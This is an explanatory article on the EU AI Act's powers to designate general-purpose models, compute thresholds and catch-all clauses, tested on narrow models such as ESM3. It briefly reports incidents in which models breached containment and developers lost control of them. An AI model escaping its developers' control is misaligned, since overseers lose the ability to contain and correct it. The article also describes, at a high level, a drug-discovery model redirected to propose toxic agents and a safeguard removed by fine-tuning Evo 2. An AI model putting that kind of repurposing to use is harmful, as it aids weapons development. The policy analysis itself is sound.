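# Powers to bring a specific dangerous AI model under regulation: designation and catch-all clauses

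## How laws decide which AI models they cover

Every law on artificial intelligence needs a rule of scope that determines which models, products and companies must comply. Legislators usually set this rule in advance, based on the size of the model, the size of the company or a list of uses. A narrow model, which is built for one field such as protein design or finding software flaws and has little ability outside it, can fall outside all three criteria and still be dangerous.

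Two legal tools can cover cases that the general test misses. A designation power lets an authority place one named model, product or firm under a set of duties by an individual decision. A catch-all clause covers items that appear on no list if they meet a stated condition about risk, use or user. Regulators of exports, medicines and financial firms relied on such tools well before anyone drafted an AI statute.

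### Models and systems

A model is the trained part of an AI product, a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input into an output. A system combines a model with an interface, filters, other software and sometimes other models. For example, a chatbot is a system that contains a language model.

In the European Union's AI Act, the difference between models and systems determines who has which duties. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) recounts that the drafters began with systems and made the provider of the system the main accountable party. After ChatGPT appeared during the legislative process, lawmakers added a parallel regime for general-purpose models, which have significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act now places duties on providers of these models, providers of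 systems, and those who put the systems to use.

This scheme fits narrow models poorly. A protein model that a laboratory publishes as bare weights has no particular use until somebody builds something on it. If the weights are open, meaning that anyone can download them, the laboratory cannot recall them, and a downloader can leave out any filters the laboratory put into its own product. The danger may also come from combining models. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, points out that one biological model's output can serve as another's input, so the pair can do more than either alone.

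### Five ways to draw the line

The best-known rule for deciding which models a law covers is the compute threshold, a cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026), a legal study of one protein-design model, describes the EU's two thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines treat the use of more than 10^23 operations, together with an ability to generate language or turn text into images or video, as the sign of a general-purpose model. Above 10^25 operations, the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk", its term for a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and stricter duties apply.

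A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and an official can check it without understanding what the model does. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and Meyers and colleagues, whose paper had support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, expect it to become a poor one as small specialised models improve. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, tried to address this with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that thresholds are impractical for biological tools because these need so little compute, and that a developer can easily manipulate the share of biological data that determines whether a model counts as biological.

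Lawmakers can instead list the uses that worry them, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and attach duties to systems used for those purposes. This suits harms that arise when a product is used as its seller intends. It suits misuse badly, because a developer would register a drug-design program under that purpose even if someone could also use it to design poisons.

Some laws instead cover companies above a revenue or user threshold. The reasoning is that large firms can handle the paperwork and that a product with many users can hurt many people. These thresholds can miss a university group that posts model weights online, since it may earn nothing from them and not know how many people use them. The harm from a dangerous biological design also does not depend on the number of customers.

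Individual designation lets a regulator bring a specific model under regulation. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that a model below the compute threshold has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models in the systemic-risk tier. This power seems suited to small, dangerous models, but Hopkins stresses that it covers only general-purpose models, and a narrow model may not qualify.

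The last way is a catch-all clause, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) explain in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that the treaty defines its subject broadly, to include any toxic chemical that can harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Its verification measures are based on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. A compound that nobody has made before is not on any schedule, but it is still a chemical weapon if somebody uses it as a weapon.

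The treaty also helps to distinguish three powers that writers on AI law often confuse. The broad definition covers the new compound without any official decision, and whoever holds the compound has to work out their own legal position. The member states would have to amend a list to bring the compound under the schedules, and the amendment would then bind everybody who handles it, including people nobody had in mind. A designation also needs a decision, but it binds only the party it names. If a regulator designates one laboratory's toxin model, an identical model from another laboratory stays unregulated until the regulator designates that one too.

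These approaches differ in who bears the uncertainty about whether a model is covered. Under a catch-all clause, developers must decide for themselves and may guess wrong. A designation power leaves the public exposed to the risk until the authority notices the model. Amending a list gives everyone the clearest rule, but the procedure is usually slower and the description broad enough to cover similar, harmless models. Some powers combine these approaches. For example, the US Commerce Department can act on a general concern about risk by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a stated export now needs a licence.

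### A drug-discovery model turned around

An experiment published in 2022 shows how a narrow model can fall outside these rules. Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on science and arms control, had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for drugs against rare and communicable diseases, to talk about how AI in drug discovery could be misused. The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them, normally penalising predicted toxicity. For the talk, staff changed the scoring to reward toxicity instead.

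The run took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. It produced about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new structures that the software predicted to be more toxic than VX.

The molecules were only predicted to be toxic. The company made and tested none of them, and chose not to narrow the results down any further. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the work demonstrated how easily someone can redirect such a model but left open whether the particular molecules are toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that theory had repeatedly proved easier than practice in past weapons programmes, and that regulating on this evidence could be premature.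 Brackmann and colleagues, who work at the two Swiss institutions that organise the conference, called the result a wake-up call but added that the routes to traditional agents are already known and so easier to follow than new ones.

How easily the software was redirected matters more for scope than the six hours it took to run, because compute thresholds count only the computation used in training. A desktop computer that performs a trillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to reach 10^23 operations and about 300,000 years to reach 10^25, so a model trained on ordinary laboratory machines will not come near either threshold. A list of regulated uses that names recruitment and credit scoring also does not cover the search for new medicines. The EU's designation power does not apply either, because it is limited to general-purpose models and a program that proposes molecules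 is hardly general-purpose.

The remaining option is a catch-all clause, which also fits this case poorly. Changing the scoring made the software dangerous, so there was little in the model itself to warn anyone. The company's staff had no harmful aim and suspected nothing. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes them as writing, "The thought had never previously struck us." A clause that depends on what a developer knows or suspects would not have applied to them before the invitation arrived.

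### How much danger do biological models add?

If narrow AI models add little danger, it matters little in practice that the law doesn't cover them. Researchers disagree about how much danger they add. Most of the disagreement is over biological AI models, which are trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, for biological tasks.

Peppin and colleagues, who include staff of the model developers Cohere and Mistral AI, reviewed the evidence available in 2024 and found no immediate risk. Their evidence on language models came from controlled exercises. RAND, a US research institute, had 45 people plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well, and the language model did not significantly improve the plans. OpenAI found no significant effect in an exercise with 100 participants. Peppin and colleagues had less evidence to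 review on biological models, and knew of no case in which misuse of one had caused real-world harm. They argued that these tools still fail in unexpected ways, that good training data are scarce and often proprietary, and that turning a design into a working agent takes money, materials and laboratory skill that software does not supply. They also wrote that dismissing the future risk would be irresponsible, and advised policymakers to look harder at models built for biology and less at general-purpose models as a class. This advice gives some support to rules aimed at narrow models, even though the paper is sceptical about the immediate risk.

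Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the main reply to the argument from skill in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND publication. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that people supposedly cannot get from written instructions. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses for a bomb, and they report that three language models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Qureshi and colleagues place another RAND report on the same side, *Mitigating Risks at the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Luckey and colleagues, 2025), which was written in response to the 2023 executive order.

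Brent and McKelvey tested general-purpose language models, though, and accurate guidance does not guarantee that a person will succeed in the lab. Their work therefore does not refute what Peppin and colleagues say about biological tools, but it weakens the premise that a lack of skill prevents misuse. If a chatbot can supply some of the missing skill, that barrier protects less well against someone who uses a chatbot and a biological model together. According to an assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center, the most immediate misuse risk comes from language models and open biological tools lowering barriers.

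The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and the results differ mainly by whether the work was done on a computer or in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a randomised study of 153 people in which language models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks, although they made modest progress on intermediate steps. In another study, limited to computer work, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The paper also reports that researchers used two biological models, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of these viruses were viable. That result is hard to reconcile with the 2024 view of these tools as brittle. However, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start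 to finish with experiments to confirm it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the newer studies suggest that AI systems can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed before anyone relies on this. It also cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

Part of the disagreement is about arithmetic. Biosecurity analysts describe an attack as a chain of steps from intention to release, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

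P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

Qureshi and colleagues use seven steps and judge, subjectively by their own account, that the protein-design model they studied could make four of them easier. To use invented numbers, if a tool raised the chance of success at each of four steps by half, the overall chance would rise about fivefold, because 1.5⁴ is roughly 5.1. An overall chance of one in a million would become about one in 200,000. Peppin and colleagues focus on how small the chance stays while the laboratory steps remain hard, and their critics focus on how much it rises. Both can be right, and the appropriate response depends on how many people try and how much harm one success would do.

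Hopkins argues that language models may help more people to mount an attack, whereas biological models could increase the maximum harm from an attack or a laboratory accident. If she is right, Peppin and colleagues' argument that biological models are useful mainly to states and skilled groups offers little reassurance, because those users could cause that maximum harm. However, her claim is about what future models could do, and she offers no measurement. On the present record, a regulator would fail if the law required proof that a biological model had already caused harm, but might succeed with some models if it required only proof of a dangerous capability.

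### Trained from scratch, or adapted

The scope problem takes different forms in biology and cybersecurity. Evo 2's developers trained it from scratch on about nine trillion DNA base pairs, so it handles DNA and is not based on a general-purpose model. A company that wants a model for finding software flaws will usually take a general-purpose language model and train it further on code and security work. People use the resulting model for specialised work, but it can normally still do general tasks such as summarising a contract or planning a holiday.

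An adapted cyber model may well count as general-purpose because its base model did. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations refers to the cumulative compute used in training, so the operations used to train the base model arguably count toward it. It is harder to decide whether the company that built the base model or the one that adapted it should be responsible for the adapted model. For a biological model trained from scratch, it is unclear whether rules for general-purpose models apply at all. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, complicates matters further because the small model can acquire a skill without the compute that first produced it.

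Biological AI models can also be adapted after release. As a safeguard, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. Another team later trained the published model further on such viruses. Chan and colleagues report that this gave the model a modest version of an ability the safeguard was meant to prevent. An assessment at release would have missed that ability.

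### Five questions for any such power

Powers over single models, products or firms come from very different bodies of law. The same five questions make them comparable.

1. What can the power reach? It may apply to a model, a system, a company or an export, and it may require that a model be general-purpose before anything else happens.
2. What must somebody find? The standard can be actual harm, a tested capability, similarity to models that the law already covers, or a suspicion about a user. Under a catch-all clause the developer often has to make this judgement alone.
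3. What procedure applies? This includes who can start a case, whether the authority has to hear the developer first, how long it takes, and whether a court can review the outcome.
4. What duties follow? They run from keeping documents to needing a licence for each transfer, and some of them achieve little once the weights are open.
5. How does a designation end? It may lapse on a date, end when the developer shows that circumstances have changed, or continue until the authority chooses to lift it.

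## The European Commission's power to designate general-purpose models

The AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which triggers extra duties. Lawmakers wrote the conditions for designation with large and widely used models in mind, so the power is harder to use against small, dangerous ones.

### Two routes into the systemic-risk tier

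The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model falls in the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Point (b) lets the Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a).

According to the explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, "high-impact" capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model therefore qualifies by comparison with the leading models, not because it can do a particular dangerous thing. The standard rises as the leading models improve, so a model that met it in 2025 could fall short two years later without having become any safer.

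Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 operations. Under the recital, this total includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well as the initial training. For example, a hypothetical company might train a general model with 9 × 10^24 operations and then use another 2 × 10^24 to train it for security work. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 would be over the threshold.

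A model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations can still be classified as having systemic risk. It meets point (a) if tests show that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but someone has to run the tests and agree on what the results mean. The recital presents individual designation as a complement to the compute threshold.

### From notification to reassessment

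The provider of a model that meets point (a) starts the procedure by notifying the European Commission. It must do so within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. A developer that has planned a training run above 10^25 operations may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends.

The provider can use the notification to argue that its model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, it rejects them and the model stays classified as presenting systemic risk. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it.

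That last power covers providers who fail to notify the Commission of a model that presents systemic risks. Article 52(4) gives the Commission a broader power to designate a general-purpose model using the criteria in Annex XIII. The provider of a model that doesn't meet the condition in Article 51(1)(a) doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the Commission has to find the model itself or hear about it from someone else.

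Under the Act, a scientific panel can send a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for the panel, most of them academics, on renewable 24-month terms.

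An alert must explain the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a point of contact at the provider. Under the implementing regulation, reproduced in *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (springlex.netlify.app, 2025), a simple majority of the panel's members must also support the alert, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. After informing the board of member-state representatives, the Commission can then use its investigative powers to assess the model.

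The provisions are slightly inconsistent, because Article 52(4) mentions only alerts on the first ground, while Article 51(1)(b) mentions qualified alerts without that limit. This has little practical effect, since the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative and no alert obliges it to do so. More importantly, the panel needs only a reasonable suspicion to issue an alert, so it could act on alarming test results without waiting for an attack.

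A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) can request a reassessment six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 sets no expiry date for designations.

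As written, Article 52 puts the provider of a smaller model in a weaker position than the provider of a very large one. A provider above the threshold can make its case when it notifies the Commission, but a provider below it has no comparable opportunity before the decision. The requirement for new reasons also seems to rule out a later request based only on the claim that the Commission misread the evidence. Any right to a hearing before the decision would have to come from elsewhere in EU law.

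The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission must consider seven criteria when deciding whether a model is equivalent to those with high-impact capabilities. *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a copy from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists them as they stood before the 2026 amendments to the Act.

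| Point | Criterion | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Size |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data, measured for example in tokens (the small pieces into which developers divide data) | Size |
| (c) | Training compute, in FLOP or estimated from cost, time or energy use | Size |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each | Capability |
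| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks the model can do without more training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use | Capability |
| (f) | High impact on the EU's internal market due to reach, presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access | Market reach |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Market reach |

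The annex doesn't weight its criteria or set a minimum score, and the recital calls for an overall assessment. However, the European Commission writes in its published answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation. Reach alone might also be enough, because the recital treats a significant market impact as an alternative to high capabilities. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published an external study of the reach criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025).

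Suppose the Commission wanted to designate a small general-purpose model with one dangerous skill, which a university had released as open weights. The three size criteria would count against designation. The reach criteria wouldn't help much, because they count only registered users. That leaves criteria (d) and (e). Most of the factors named in (e) measure breadth, so a model that is exceptional at only one thing would score poorly on them.

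The Commission could best argue that (e) covers evaluations of capability in general and gives those factors only as examples. A test showing that the model could find and exploit serious software flaws would then count, even if the model was mediocre at everything else. This reading is reasonable, but the Commission would still have to explain why one skill made the model equivalent to the most advanced general-purpose models.

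### Changing the threshold for everyone

The Commission can also change the general rule, rather than designate one model, by adopting a delegated act, which is secondary legislation adopted under powers in the AI Act. Article 51(3) lets it amend the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators, and Article 52(4) lets it update the criteria in Annex XIII.

Unlike a designation, these powers don't single out one model. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^24 operations, the presumption would also cover every general-purpose model with training compute between the new threshold and the old one, harmless or not. Amending Annex XIII would only change what the Commission has to consider in later cases.

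Governments and experts have been arguing about the threshold since at least 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now sits on the scientific panel, supported revising it and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025, and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

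Seven months after that planned briefing, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months.

The Commission has responded that it is watching developments and has the power to act. In a set of questions and answers online by March 2025, it said it could adjust the threshold or add others so that the rule continued to single out the most advanced models. It does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to do so by December 2026.

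The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, didn't settle the dispute either. The Commission's edition of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Articles 51 and 52, so the figure is still 10^25. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the provisions on general-purpose models continue to apply as planned, although the Omnibus delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems.

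A compute threshold can go out of date in two opposite ways. As hardware improves, more companies can afford 10^25 operations and the tier fills with models that are no longer exceptional, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But training methods also improve, so developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Capable models then increasingly fall below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it or for the Commission to designate models more often.

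The French and German proposal addresses the first problem but makes the second worse. If the threshold rose to 10^26, general-purpose models between the current threshold and the new one would lose the presumption. The Commission would have to show that each one it still worried about met the capability test, or designate it individually. A higher threshold is easier to defend if the Commission is willing and able to use its designation power, but there is little evidence so far on whether it is.

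### What designation brings

A designated model's provider keeps the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Article 55, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, adds the duties for systemic risk. A chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four of them:

- evaluating the model, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
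- assessing and mitigating possible systemic risks
- monitoring, reporting and dealing with serious incidents
- maintaining adequate cybersecurity

The law firm's chart shows that free and open-source models are exempt from two of the ordinary documentation duties, but it shows no exemption from these four. Designation could therefore significantly affect a laboratory that publishes its model's weights. Its effect would depend heavily on timing, because testing before release can change the decision to release the model, but cybersecurity does little to protect weights that anyone can already download.

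The Commission can enforce these duties in stages. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that under Article 91 the Commission can require providers of general-purpose models to supply documents and other information. If this information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

The European Commission's *Article 93* page describes what the Commission can do next. Where necessary and appropriate, it can request that a provider comply with its duties, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can also request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The AI Office may begin a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission makes any of these requests.

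Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its global annual turnover for ignoring a request for information, answering it misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 come under the Act's rules only from 2 August 2027.

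Several of these powers don't seem to require designation. Article 91 also covers the ordinary duties of general-purpose providers, and the Article 93 power to request that a model be restricted or withdrawn is not expressly limited to the systemic-risk tier. If an alarming general-purpose model fell below the threshold, the Commission could start by asking questions. Designation adds a continuing duty on the provider to look for systemic risks and reduce them, so that the Commission doesn't have to discover each problem itself.

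### The record to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after the Commission's investigative powers became applicable. According to Mondaq, one set concerned safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

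The panel began work in the same year. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, reports that the Commission appointed the members in June. They held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The panel then contributed questions to requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. At the November meeting, members discussed the scope of their first work on several subjects, including cyber risk and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

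The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no qualified alert and no designation. News coverage up to December 2026 also appears to report neither, whether for a model below the threshold or any other. The list that Article 52(6) requires would be the firmest evidence on designations. Little should be read into this absence, because the panel had existed for only about six months and was still deciding what to work on, and the AI Office had more urgent business with the largest developers. But no public example yet shows how the Commission would weigh the seven criteria or how long a case would take.

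The AI Office's use of its powers also suggests that it is likely to notice models from prominent companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose incidents had already made the news. A university group with a small model would not attract the same attention, and the Office would receive no notification about it. The panel's alerts would matter most in such a case, provided that some of its members happened to know the field.

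### Why the power stops at general-purpose models

Both routes in Article 51(1) follow the same opening words, "A general-purpose AI model shall be classified". The Commission can therefore use point (b) only to move a model that is already general-purpose from the ordinary tier to the stricter one. It must first settle whether the model is general-purpose, and then use the seven criteria in Annex XIII to decide whether the model belongs in the stricter tier.

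Article 3 contains the definitions that determine which models the Commission can designate as general-purpose, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* prints them alongside the text. Article 3(63) sets the test of generality and excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A narrow model fails the generality test almost by definition, however much harm it could do.

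Article 3(65) restricts the power a second time by requiring a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A narrow model that could help somebody design a more transmissible virus therefore wouldn't pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense, even if it were as dangerous as any model in the tier. Much of the rest of the definition would suit such a model, since it includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety and public security that can spread at scale along the chain of companies and people who build on a model.

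The Commission can't solve this with a delegated act. It could add a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences, like the one in President Biden's revoked order, but that threshold, like any new criterion in Annex XIII, would still apply only to general-purpose models. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, the Act can be amended only through the legislative procedure, apart from certain parts that the Commission can adapt, such as the threshold. The answers don't list the definition of a general-purpose model among those parts.

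These limits affect cyber and biological models differently. A cyber model adapted from a general-purpose one will often satisfy Article 3(63). The Commission would then have to show equivalence, and the word "impact" in Article 51(1)(b) might help it do so. The recital and point (f) of Annex XIII link impact to market reach, which a specialist tool may lack, but Article 3(65) also covers a significant impact from foreseeable harm to security or health. The Commission could use this wider meaning to designate a little-used model with a serious offensive capability, though it has not yet had to defend that reading in a known case.

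A protein or DNA model trained from scratch must first pass the test of generality. The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII shows that lawmakers considered such data, but not that they meant to cover narrow models, because a general-purpose model may handle sequences as well as text. Whether a purely biological model could count as general-purpose depends on the meaning of "a wide range of distinct tasks", which the Commission has addressed in its guidelines.

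## Could the Commission designate a protein-design model?

Both Hopkins and Qureshi et al. use ESM3, a family of protein models from 2024, to test the limits of the AI Act. Under the Commission's current guidelines, probably none of these models counts as general-purpose, so the Commission could not designate them as posing systemic risk. It is easier to argue from the Act itself that they are general-purpose, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

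### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. ESM3 handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together. Its developers converted all three into tokens, hid some of the tokens and trained the model to predict them. A user can therefore supply part of this information and have the model predict the rest. For example, a biologist can specify the positions of the few atoms that make an enzyme work, add a keyword for the type of enzyme, and get a complete protein built around those atoms.

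*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes using ESM3 to design a protein that glows green. The developers first made 96 of the model's designs and found one that glowed about 50 times more dimly than natural versions, according to Biohub's *ESM3*, their announcement of the model. Starting from that design, the model generated another 96, several of which were about as bright as natural ones. The brightest shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. ESM3 can therefore design working proteins that are very different from any in nature, at least for a harmless and heavily studied kind of protein.

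ESM3 comes in three sizes, with about 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, published the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter version, ESM3-open, under a non-commercial licence. It has kept the weights of the two larger models, which users can reach only through an online service.

As a precaution, Hayes and colleagues removed 10.6 million sequences from the open version's training data that resembled those of viruses or of organisms on a US list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also deleted 14% of the keywords that users can enter to describe a protein's function. They compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the correlation was 0.17, against 0.28 for a model trained without the filter. For other proteins, the filter made almost no difference.

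### How much compute each model used

The guidelines' main test for a general-purpose model includes a threshold of 10^23 operations, so the compute used for each version of ESM3 matters. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest model, whereas Hopkins gives about 10^24 for the largest. The original ESM3 paper shows that Hopkins is right.

For models of this type, developers usually estimate training compute (C) from the number of parameters (P) and the number of tokens processed in training (D):

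C ≈ 6 × P × D

The factor of six reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to adjust the model afterwards. Qureshi and colleagues pair the smallest model with 771 billion tokens, which would give:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

This is about 165 times less than the figure they report, and about 15 times below the threshold in the guidelines. Even this estimate is too high, because 771 billion is the number of unique tokens in the whole dataset and the small models processed fewer than that. Hayes and colleagues list the following training runs:

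| Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion (shorter run) | about 80 billion | 6.72 × 10^20 | about 150 times below |
| 1.4 billion (longer run) | about 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | about 37 times below |
| 7.7 billion | about 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | about 4 times below |
| 98.5 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | about 11 times above |

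Only the largest model passes 10^23. The guidelines allow developers' estimates to be off by 30%, which is far too little to change any of these results.

The error matters because Qureshi and colleagues base their case on the open version, which a malicious user could copy and run privately. The compute figure they give for it is that of the largest model, whose weights are not public. No ESM3 model in the original paper has both open weights and enough compute to pass the threshold.

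### The test of generality

Article 3(63) requires a model to display significant generality, be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and be suitable for integration into a variety of downstream systems. Qureshi and colleagues think ESM3 plainly meets the third condition, because other software can use its output to screen mutations or rank candidate proteins. The first two conditions are harder to meet.

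The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, support different answers. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, "should be considered" general enough. In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the training data itself, as when a model predicts hidden tokens. ESM3 was trained this way, and even its smallest version has more than a billion parameters. However, Recital 99 describes large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model and mentions text, audio, images and video. It doesn't exclude proteins, but it suggests that lawmakers were thinking of models that produce content for people.

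According to Qureshi and colleagues, *Biological tools and the EU AI Act* (Moulange, Nelson and Wünn, January 2025) concludes that the Act does not easily accommodate foundation models that specialise in one field. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines by six months, so the difficulty begins with the Act's own wording.

Paragraph 17 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out a test based on Recital 98. The test combines a training compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP with an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

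ESM3 shows how much this translation changes the result. One of the Commission's examples, a language model with 1.54 billion parameters, processed 18 trillion tokens in training. The 1.4-billion-parameter ESM3 processed about 320 billion, less than 2% as many. It has enough parameters for Recital 98, but by the Commission's standard its developers did not train it on a large amount of data.

The Commission first considered a lower threshold of 10^22 operations, which its working paper proposed, according to a law firm's comparison, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The medium ESM3 would have exceeded that threshold, but the open version would not. The Commission raised the threshold after finding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from academic groups and other non-commercial developers. It considered these unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

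The Commission emphasizes language because, in its view, models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of capabilities (paragraph 19). Under paragraph 20, a model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that misses the criterion is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can competently do a wide range of them.

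Hopkins, like Qureshi and colleagues, also relies on Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences, but that mention is as compatible with a general-purpose model as with a narrow one. Qureshi and colleagues further cite Recital 110, which includes lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks, but a chatbot that helps somebody make a weapon would fit that recital just as well.

### Protein sequences as a language

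Hopkins suggests two ways for the Commission to bring ESM3 within its guidelines. The first is to accept protein sequences as language. The guidelines do not expressly require human language, and amino acids combine into meaningful sequences somewhat as words combine into sentences. She notes that the chip company Nvidia described Evo 2, the DNA model, as using the "language of life". Hayes and colleagues call ESM3 a language model. The Commission also counts computer code as text, so it does not limit language to what people speak.

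This reading is more consistent with the word itself than with the Commission's reason for choosing it. People can use English to explain a contract or plan a journey, and code to express solutions to a very wide range of problems, but a protein sequence describes only a protein. The reading would also be hard to limit. A chess game can be written as a string of symbols with strict rules, yet the guidelines give a chess model as an example of one outside the criterion.

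Qureshi and colleagues reject the reading partly because, they say, ESM3 receives no human-language input at any stage. This is slightly overstated, since Hayes and colleagues trained the main models with 68,103 function keywords, and ESM3 can both accept and predict such terms. But choosing terms from a fixed vocabulary is very different from conversation, so the keywords do little to support Hopkins's case.

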